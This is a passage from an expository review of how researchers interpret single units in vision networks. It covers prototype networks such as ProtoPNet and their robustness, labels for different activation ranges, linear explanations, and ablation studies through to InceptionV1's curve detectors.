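Rescaling every h to the same length removes the rest. Most vision transformers normalise each patch's list just before the small network in each layer. This gives all the lists nearly the same length, so the condition nearly holds for units in that network. A learned adjustment follows the normalisation, but we can count it as part of the weights and the constant b. The usual normalisation in convolutional networks adjusts each channel across many images, so the lengths still vary.

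Even in a transformer, w may be far from every list that a real photograph produces. The unit then ranks photographs by their closeness to w, but it would be odd to call w a typical case.

A paper that uses the word "prototype" therefore may not measure distance at all. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) learn 1,000 "prototypes" from the internal lists of DINOv3 and use them to predict brain activity. They score a patch by multiplying its list with the prototype's, as an ordinary unit would, and illustrate each prototype with some of the images that activate it most. They call the score cosine similarity, which is accurate only if every list, treated as a vector, has length 1.

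### Networks that measure closeness by design

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network whose units do store typical cases. ProtoPNet identifies bird species in four steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position.
2. Each prototype unit stores a list p of the same size. It measures the distance d between p and the list at each position, and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number.
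3. The unit's output is its highest score over the 49 positions.
4. A final layer multiplies these outputs by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

The logarithmic formula gives its highest value when d is 0, so no input can excite a prototype unit more than the stored case does. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a distance of 3.6 scores 0.07. If a prototype unit stored the list (1, 0), the input (3, 3) would be at a distance of 3.6 and score only 0.07, although it excites the ordinary unit most.

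During training, one penalty pushes each photograph to have some patch close to a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. This fits an early definition from Rosch's work, in which a prototype is the member that shares most with its own category and least with others. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype p with the closest list from a real training photograph of the species, so a user can look at the stored case. With ten such cases per species, the method falls between storing a single prototype and storing many exemplars.

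For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network gave the bird's head a score of 6.5 for similarity to a stored head, and its wing a score of 4.4 for similarity to a stored wing. On 200 species, ProtoPNets ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final layer is simple, its predictions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes correspond to meaningful parts of real images. Chen and colleagues point out that the strongest example of an ordinary unit, which one could also call a prototype, plays no part in the network's calculation, so an explanation based on it may be wrong about how the network reached its prediction.

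A single stored patch can still leave the concept unclear. If it shows a blue wing, a user can't tell whether the unit compares colour or shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, replace the stored point with a ball. The user sees all the training patches inside the ball and might notice, for example, that they are all the same shade of blue. The similarity score is the same everywhere inside the ball and decreases outside it. Training penalises large balls, and Ma and colleagues discard balls that contain no patches. The modified networks are about as accurate as the originals.

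The ball resembles a prototype with a scope, but it poses a problem for the view. Everything inside the ball gets the same score, so the unit no longer separates the most typical members from the less typical ones. To name the concept, the user also has to work out what several examples have in common, which brings back the difficulties of labelling a unit by its strongest examples.

### Whether the network's similarity matches ours

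"This looks like that" is a good explanation only if the two patches look alike to a person for the same reasons that they are close in the network. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in both directions.

They first looked for image changes that people can't see but that alter the network's matches. In one example, a ProtoPNet correctly matched a bird's head with a stored head. After they added noise too faint to see, the bird's stomach matched the stored head even better than its real head had. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. They then tried to move the match of each of the five most active prototypes to another place in 200 correctly classified photographs. The table gives the share of photographs in which they succeeded for at least one prototype.

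| Network inside the ProtoPNet | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 | with added adversarial noise | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | with added adversarial noise | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Training on deliberately disturbed images makes the matches much more stable, but the networks lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

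A user is unlikely to meet this worst-case noise by chance, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to it too. In a second experiment, closer to practice, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. Compression leaves faint marks that people barely notice. With ResNet-18, the network correctly classified 80.2% of test photographs when they compressed the same species again, but only 44.8% of the original test photographs. Similarity scores also dropped sharply in the examples they examined, although the birds looked the same.

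The compression marks had evidently become part of what the network compares. A user who looks at the stored patch sees a wing or a head and has no reason to think of file compression. As with the X-ray unit that responds to a hospital's markings, the network's designers can fix this by changing the data, but someone must first suspect compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed half of all training pictures at random, accuracy was 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the originals. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

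### Whether the box shows what drives the unit

ProtoPNet also shows the user where in the photograph it found the match. It enlarges the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the pixels with the top 5% of scores. However, the list at each grid position depends on that position's whole receptive field, which can extend far outside the box.

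In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each test photograph, they took the most active prototype and drew its box using the top 10% of pixels. They then searched for the small changes outside the box that would most lower the prototype's score. If only the contents of the box mattered, these changes would not affect the score.

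| Network | Fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG16 inside | 7.0% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet after retraining | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The first row and the last two use ResNet-34. The second uses VGG16, whose smaller receptive fields probably explain why the score falls less there. For the last row, Sacha and colleagues passed each training photograph through the network twice, once with everything outside the active region masked, and penalised differences between the two grids of scores. They also covered random parts of the training photographs. These changes nearly solve the problem without reducing accuracy on normal photographs.

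TesNet scores a patch by projecting it onto the prototype, as an ordinary unit roughly does, rather than by measuring distance. Sacha and colleagues suggest that this makes it more robust, but part of the gap between the two networks' score drops may come from their different scales. If the squared distance d² doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's score falls by 15%, from 4.61 to 3.93. For vectors of length 1, the same change lowers the projection by only 0.5%, from 0.995 to 0.990. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller, with ProtoPNet losing 8.2 percentage points and TesNet 5.8.

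Like the invisible noise, these are worst-case changes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses broader and milder tests. It compares ProtoPNet with two successors: ProtoPool, in which species can share prototypes, and PIP-Net, which stores no separate prototypes and treats each channel as a prototype. The tests cover birds, cars, animals against unfamiliar backgrounds, and animals with several labels each. Of the 22 measures, 13 are new to this field.

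To check the boxes, they add random noise outside them instead of searching for the most harmful change. To check stability, they slightly change the brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness and compression of the whole image at once. They also replace the enlarged grid with a method that traces a prototype's score back through the network to the pixels, because enlarging the grid assumes that each grid position depends only on its own part of the image. Schlinge and colleagues consider these models not yet reliable enough to support people's decisions, citing earlier studies in which users struggled to guess a network's prediction from such explanations.

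### Typical cases as corners

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors describes concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour and weight. Anything on a straight line between two members is also a member, and the prototype is the most central point of the region. But an extreme case can also be the standard for comparison.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that vision transformers work in this second way. They studied DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They hypothesise that the network describes each patch by its nearness to several landmarks, called archetypes, which lie at the corners of regions rather than their centres. A patch might be near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its list of numbers is the sum of these three contributions.

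The design of a transformer partly supports this idea. Attention has several parallel parts, called heads, and each outputs a weighted average of lists of numbers, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Such an average always lies inside the region whose corners are those lists. The network then adds the heads' outputs together.

Fel and colleagues tested the idea on real images by reconstructing each image's patches as weighted averages of a few archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, the reconstructions were as accurate as those of a sparse autoencoder, which describes each patch as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary (here 32,000 entries). The comparison isn't entirely even, because archetypes chosen for one image can suit it better than a dictionary shared by all images. They also found that a straight line between two patches soon leaves the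 area where real patches lie, while a path through neighbouring patches stays close to it. They call the evidence preliminary and note that other structures could produce the same patterns.

If the hypothesis is right, it would partly rescue the prototype view for ordinary units. Suppose the inputs to a unit fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A unit with w = (1, 0) is most active at (4, 0), and in general w·h is always highest at a corner of such a region. The most exciting input would then be a landmark of the layer rather than an arbitrary extreme. But the activation still wouldn't measure closeness to that landmark. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 3) both give an activation of 1, although their distances from the corner are 3 and about 4.2.

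Archetypes also belong to a whole layer, not to single units, and the layer's activations alone may not determine them. Fel and colleagues prove that different sets of regions can add up to the same overall region. They suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to find which set the network uses.

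## The view that a unit's concept must cover its whole range of activity

A unit's weaker responses often come from things that don't resemble what activates it most strongly. One unit in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs, so a label based on its strongest images misses the dogs. If a unit instead measured closeness to a typical lamp, its weak responses would come from things that look a little like that lamp, and we could work out most of its behaviour from the strongest examples.

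On this view, a unit's concept must also account for weak and moderate activity. Network Dissection describes only the top 0.5% of activations, but the network has no such threshold. The next layer multiplies every activation by a weight, whether the activation is large or small. Suppose again that the invented lamp unit has an activation of 5 on each of its 60 strong images and 1 on each of its 400 weak ones. Its activations total 300 on the strong images and 400 on the weak ones. If the unit's effect on later layers is proportional to its activation, the weak images of moons, headlights and plates together have more effect than the strong images that gave the unit the label "lamp".

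### How much the strongest images account for

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the photographs by the unit's average activation and added up the sizes of the changes. The table shows what share of a unit's total effect comes from the photographs that activate it most strongly.

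| Images included | First layer | Last convolutional stage | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN bases its descriptions on 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. Each of the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. However, the measure ignores whether a change helps or harms the network. Small random effects on tens of thousands of images therefore add up instead of cancelling out, which may make weak activity look more important than it is.

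Images that activate a unit less strongly also tend to show different things. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng took the most interpretable units in two networks and drew random images from each unit's top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple patterns continued to fit better than labels for objects.

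Part of this is arithmetic. Those 50,000 ImageNet photographs include only 50 of each category, and a unit's top 1% is 500 images, so even for a perfect detector of one category, at least 90% of the top 1% must show something else. If the unit's activation drops to nearly zero after the first 50 images, the category is still a good label, but if it only drops by half, the label leaves out a lot of the unit's activity.

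### A separate formula for each range

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divide a unit's activations into levels and label each level separately. They start from the formulas of Mu and Andreas, which combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

1. Run the annotated images through the network and collect all the unit's non-zero activations.
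2. Sort these numbers into five groups with k-means, a procedure that puts values close to one another in the same group. The smallest and largest values in a group set the limits of a range.
3. For each range, mark the pixels where the enlarged activation map falls within it.
4. For each of these five masks, find the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, and we want to divide them into three groups. K-means gives 0.1–0.3, 2.0–2.2 and 6.0. Groups of equal size would put 0.3 with 2.0, and 2.2 with 6.0. La Rosa and colleagues chose k-means to avoid splitting the activations that belong to one concept. They settled on five groups because 10 or 15 mostly produced the same labels.

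Five searches per unit would normally take too long, so the method first uses the sizes and positions of the concepts' regions to estimate the highest IoU each formula could have. It skips any formula whose estimate is too low for it to be the best match. In a test on 100 units, this cut the average number of formulas that needed a full calculation from 39,656 to 129.

These results are for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. "Default" labels are explained below. For the last column, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

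| Range | Average IoU | Units with a default label | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest range has the best score but the least informative labels. Most combine only colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours and something very common, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few labels appear for many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They conclude that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random.

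The high IoU is consistent with this, because large areas can overlap that much by chance. If a formula covers half of all pixels and the unit's range covers a random third, they overlap on a sixth of the pixels and together cover two thirds. The IoU is then 0.25, almost as high as the average for the lowest range.

A range seems to be uninformative when it is close to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also studied a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative. There, the middle range, which contains zero, had a default label for 95% of units, while the lowest and highest ranges each had one for only 5%. Strongly negative activity can therefore have a specific label too, and a method that uses only the highest activations will miss it.

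In ResNet-18, labels often become more specific from a unit's lowest activation range to its highest. One unit responds to streets at several levels, in increasingly specific settings. Another has unrelated labels at different levels, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. In some images, intermediate activity surrounds the object where activity is strongest. Some of this probably comes from enlarging the activation map, because interpolation puts a band of intermediate values around every peak. A label such as "sky" for that band might describe what usually surrounds the object, rather than something else the unit detects.

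La Rosa and colleagues also checked 128 units by hand and judged that about 15% had related labels in all five ranges. They call this judgement subjective. The standard is also demanding, since a unit with clear labels at high activity could fail because of a default colour label at low activity.

### Why labels shift from objects to colours

We can also keep a single range of activations and lower its threshold, rather than dividing the activations into several ranges. La Rosa and colleagues did this for 100 units, going from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. As the threshold fell, fewer labels were objects and more were colours. The painting and horse units whose labels both became "brown" at a loose threshold are early examples of this shift.

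La Rosa and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happens just because lower thresholds produce larger masks, which might match larger concepts better. First, colours and objects have similar average areas in the annotations, yet their shares of the labels move in opposite directions. Second, the mix of labels differed between ranges of equal size at the top and bottom of the activations.

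The first reason is weak if those areas are averages over the images that contain the concept, because IoU also depends on how many images contain it. In Broden, which supplied the annotations, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object. There are only 11 colour names, so each covers about 9% of all pixels on average. For a unit that is on for half of all pixels, a formula of three colours would have an IoU of about 0.21 by chance. An object that covers 1% of pixels would have an IoU of at most 0.02, even if the unit marked all of it. At a low threshold, colours would therefore score higher than such objects even if the unit's activity were unrelated to colour.

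Comparing equally large ranges of activity gives better evidence, because the masks are the same size, and it supports the claim that strong and weak activity fall on different things. But it doesn't show that a unit detects brown when "brown" is its best label at a low threshold. That would require the label to fit the unit's mask better than it fits an equally large mask from an untrained unit.

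### Activation as a weighted sum

Five ranges with three concepts each give up to 15 concepts per unit, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to understand. They also object that any threshold discards information about how active the unit is. Their alternative is to predict the activation itself:

s(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + w_n c_n(x)

Here c₁(x) is the probability that the first concept is present in image x, and w₁ is its weight. For the invented lamp unit, an explanation might be

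s(x) = 4 × P(lit lamp) + 1 × P(bright round thing)

A round, lit lamp satisfies both concepts, "lit lamp" and "bright round thing", so the predicted activation is 5. The moon satisfies only the second and gets 1, and an empty beach gets 0. If a blurry image certainly shows something bright and round, with a 50% chance that it is a lit lamp, the prediction is 3. A formula such as "lit lamp OR bright round thing" would give the lamp and the moon the same value.

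To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first get a probability for each concept in each image, either from existing annotations or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each label separately, so one image can show several concepts. They adjust SigLIP's scores to match the probabilities in annotated data. They then fit a regression to the unit's activations on all training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Finally, they build a short explanation from the best candidates, adding one concept at a time, up to ten, and stopping when another concept would raise the correlation on separate images by less than 0.02.

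The resulting explanation for one unit is 2.45 × crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument, plus a constant. CLIP-Dissect had labelled the same unit "lobster", which covers only the crustacean term.

To test an explanation, a different SigLIP model uses it to predict the unit's activation on images held out from the fitting. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and real activations for late layers.

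| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, from annotations | Linear, from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (objects) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (small images) | not tested | not tested | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | not tested | not tested | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | not tested | not tested | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

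The linear explanations have an advantage in this comparison because they can contain several concepts, averaging 4.7 for ResNet-50, while the older methods give one label or phrase. But length doesn't fully explain their higher correlation, since in ViT-B/16 the linear explanations from SigLIP average only 1.8 concepts and still double CLIP-Dissect's correlation. Using related models to write and test the explanations also raises their scores. With an older CLIP model as the tester, the correlation for ResNet-50 falls from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

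Even so, a correlation of 0.38 means the explanation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activity (0.38 squared). Units also vary widely around this average. In vision transformers, some units reach correlations above 0.9, while about 5% of units in ViT-B/16 hardly respond to any image.

A weighted sum also can't describe every kind of unit. MILAN's example of a unit that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone, requires a logical AND. If "grass" and "animal" each have a weight of 1, the sum is 2 for both together but still 1 for grass alone, even though the unit doesn't respond to it. The method also averages each activation map, so it ignores where the unit is active. Its correlations are lower in early layers.

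Using all the images doesn't improve a label by itself. With cosine similarity, which uses all of them, *CLIP-Dissect* found the right category for only 15.9% of ResNet-50's output units, compared with 95% when it used a measure based on the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. This is one reason to convert raw scores into probabilities, which should be close to zero for the many images that don't show a concept.

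### Whether the exact cut-off matters

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses weakly activating images as counterexamples when labelling a unit. Its method, concept induction, compares images that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activate it to at most 20%, and leaves out those in between. A reasoning program then searches about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fits the first set and not the second. For a unit with a maximum of 10.90, the sets contain images above 8.72 and below 2.18, and the resulting label is "cross walk".

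To confirm a unit's label, Dalal and colleagues collect new pictures for it from Google Images. At least 80% of the pictures must activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum. Of the 64 units in the layer they studied, 20 had a label that passed this test.

They had chosen the cut-offs partly because changing them made little difference in an earlier trial. The table shows the four versions they tried and the share of retrieved pictures that activated two of the units.

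| Strong set | Weak set | Unit 48 | Unit 55 | Labels that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% of maximum | below 50% | 92% | 54% | 19 |
| at least 50% of maximum | exactly zero | 93% | 48% | 19 |
| above zero | exactly zero | 92% | 38% | 19 |
| at least 80% of maximum | below 80% | 90% | 34% | 19 |

The same 19 units pass each time, but this is weak evidence that cut-offs don't matter, even though it seems to conflict with the shift from objects to colours. Each label was a list of the 50 best categories, so many categories could change without much effect on the pictures. The categories came from objects annotated in the images, so the search was unlikely to return colours. The trial also has no results for other pictures, and a unit that responds to almost everything would pass with any label. Dalal and colleagues urge caution because the network wasn't fully trained.

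For the main experiment, Dalal and colleagues report that 91% of the final test pictures of crosswalks activated the unit to at least 8.72, but they give a median activation of 4.13. These figures can't both be right, because the first implies a median of at least 8.72. The count probably used a lower cut-off than the one stated, perhaps any activity above zero.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the method to another collection of scenes and keeps the 80% rule for confirming labels. Other recent work on vision networks also focuses on strong activity. Ji and colleagues, for example, take their labels from groups of a unit's strongest examples, which don't show what the unit responds to more weakly.

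### Whether weak activity carries a concept

A supporter of labels based on strong activity can reply that weak activity is mostly noise or doesn't affect the network's output. The default labels support the first claim for activations close to zero. The masking results count against the second, because masking even the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so each strong activation probably matters much more than each weak one.

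An effect on the output also doesn't prove that weak activity carries a concept. Later layers learned their weights with the noise present, so removing noise can change a prediction too. A better test would change only the weak activity and check which predictions get worse. For the snow unit, we could shuffle the weak activations among the images that produce them. If the weak activity is noise, shuffling should do no particular harm. If it helps the network recognise dogs, shuffling should harm predictions for dogs more than other predictions.

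We could then replace the weak activations with the values that the label "dog" predicts. If the label is right, this should preserve the network's output better than using the average activation for every image. Oikarinen and Weng made this comparison for ResNet-50, but with all levels of activity together. On a scale where the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, their best explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02 or less. They suspect that many units have no short explanation. Scoring each range separately would show whether the explanations fail mainly on weak activity or on strong activity as well.

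The best-known recent study to intervene on separate ranges concerns language models. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded how active each unit was on different kinds of text, such as business and sports news. For a given unit, the activations for one topic roughly followed a bell curve, and in the units most active for a topic, the curves for different topics often overlapped little. They assign each topic the range

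[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ is the unit's average activation for that topic, σ is the standard deviation, and τ sets how wide the range is. With an average of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and τ = 1, the range is 1.5 to 2.5.

Haider and colleagues then suppressed only the activations in one topic's range. This still impaired the model's handling of that topic, but did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching off the whole units. Some of that difference is expected, because the intervention changes fewer activations. Suppressing an equal number of activations outside the range would be a fairer comparison. The bell curves also may not appear in vision networks, since ReLU turns all negative values into zero and many units in these networks are inactive most of the time.

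## The view that a unit's concept depends on what the network uses it for

Suppressing a unit's activity tests whether the rest of the network depends on the unit, which recording its activity can't do. Suppose every weight leading out of the invented lamp unit were zero. The unit would still mark out the same lamps, respond most strongly to the same images and respond weakly to the same moons, so the label "lamp" would be as good as before by any standard based on what excites the unit. But suppressing it would not change the network's predictions.

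What excites a unit therefore shows only that its activity and the concept go together. Freiesleben asks for more. For him, a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

1. **Coactivation.** The part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

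In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems. Likewise, switching off the lamp unit should harm predictions of "bedroom" but have little effect on predictions of "beach".

Defining a unit's concept by its use also lets us say that the unit has made a mistake. Suppose a unit responds to both lamps and the moon. Switching it off makes the network lose 20 correct predictions of "bedroom" but corrects its predictions for 3 photographs of night skies that it had taken for bedrooms. The unit then helps the network by responding to lamps, and we can reasonably call its response to the moon an error. If the concept had to cover everything that excites the unit, the moon would be part of it.

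### Switching off one unit at a time

The usual test is ablation, in which researchers set a unit's activation to zero on every image and see which predictions change. This has no effect on images where the activation is already zero, so ablating the lamp unit could affect only the 460 images that activate it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They studied a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit's average activation is much higher for one category than for the rest, and compared it with how much removing the unit hurt the network's overall performance.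 The correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed single units from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and measured the accuracy for each kind separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50% for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

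The two results are compatible. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 categories with equal numbers of test images, so a drop of 50 points in one category lowers it by only 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to the damage in the worst-affected category. A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept was a weaker guide to that damage, probably because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several kinds of scene.

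For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in some category. Chance could explain part of this, because the figure uses the worst of 365 results for each unit. If removing a unit randomly switched 20 of a category's 200 test images between right and wrong, the net change would typically be about 4 or 5 images, but the worst of the 365 categories would lose about 13, or 7%. The bed and waterfall results are much larger drops, and the categories that lost accuracy are also related to what activates the units. The categories that improved slightly had no such connection.

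Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He puts the average loss for a category at around 8% and treats the 50% as an extreme case. He also expects that removing all 37 of one network's "airplane" units would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

However, removing a group of units can have a large effect even when removing any one of them has a small effect. Suppose two lamp units each add 2 points to the score for "bedroom", and the network needs 1 point to choose it. Removing either unit alone leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this kind of redundancy as one reason why ablating single units can mislead. When Zhou and colleagues removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one that most damaged accuracy for a given category, accuracy for that category fell by about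 28% after five units and by more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation can show that a trained network relies on a unit, but not that the network needed to learn a unit of that kind. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) sums up the result by saying that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. This counts against the idea that understanding selective units is the key to understanding networks in general, but not against the claim that one particular network uses one particular unit to recognise bedrooms.

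Some units seem to be idle. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most categories, some for a few, and some for none.

### Removing the units behind one kind of scene

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units from VGG-16, a convolutional network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, again trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they used the training images to rank the units by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's performance. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. For "ski resort", the four most important units were labeled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

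| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Results were similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced the average accuracy for recognising it to 53.0%, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

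This is a good answer to the complaint that the effects are small, but the experiment chose units by their importance to a scene, not by their label. It shows that the network recognises ski resorts mainly with 20 units, and that the top four have sensible labels. It doesn't show that the network uses the snow unit as a sign of snow. For that, we would want to know whether removing the unit mainly reduces accuracy on photographs with visible snow, and whether painting the snow out of a photograph has a similar effect to switching the unit off.

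Two further findings make the labels more believable. Units that were important to many scenes matched their concepts better than units that were important to one or none, as expected if concepts such as "tree" and "bed" help the network recognize many kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues also altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration lowered the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised that of the bed, head and sofa units in parts of the image that contained no such objects.

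Freiesleben's definition requires that removing a unit "takes away or changes" the concept's role, and the bed unit meets this condition. At the end of his paper, though, he asks for a network in which removing such units "destroys" that role. No single unit described so far meets that condition, since the network still recognises most of the same bedrooms without its bed unit. The second wording seems too strict for a network with redundant units, because it would imply that adding a second, identical bed unit deprives the first one of its concept.

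### Units that draw objects

An image generator offers a more direct test, because an object that a unit helps to draw should disappear from the picture when the unit is turned off. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which uses 15 convolutional layers to turn a list of 512 random numbers into a realistic picture. There is no input photograph, and a unit that is active where lampshades appear is active before they are drawn, so it can't be detecting them.

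To label such units, they compared each activation map with the objects in the finished picture, using the same IoU score as for classifiers. Then they switched off the 20 units that best matched "tree" in a GAN that generates pictures of churches. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures and left the other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new picture showed plausible walls and windows.

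They also forced the 20 units that best matched "door" to high activations at chosen positions. On a building, especially where there was already a window, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost nothing. The door units therefore help cause doors, but their effect depends on the activations of other units at the same place.

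This time the researchers chose the units by label, so the experiment links the concept to the effect, which the ski-resort experiment could not do, but only for groups of 20 units. Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also draw trees. A single unit for parts of windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet large windows often appeared while it was inactive. It is fair to say that this unit helps to draw windows, but calling it "the window unit" would overstate its role.

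### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, make the most thorough case yet for what a family of units in a vision network detects. They argue that ten units in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, each detect curves facing a particular direction. They split this into four claims: curves themselves, rather than something that accompanies them, cause the units to activate; many kinds of curve do so; the units have no second function; and together the units cover all directions.

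Optimised images of these units always show curves, even when the search rewards variety. Photographs are less clear evidence, because many of those that most activate unit 379 show clocks. To find out why, Cammarata and colleagues broke the activation down into its inputs. Before ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum, so each earlier unit contributes exactly its activation times its weight. In Feucht and Bau's toy unit, for example, most of the total comes from the third input. For the clocks, a picture made from the main contributions shows the curve of the rim.

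Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how active the unit was on each, into four groups: curves in the right direction, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away, and images without curves. Almost all the images that strongly activated the unit were curves. But strong activity is rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

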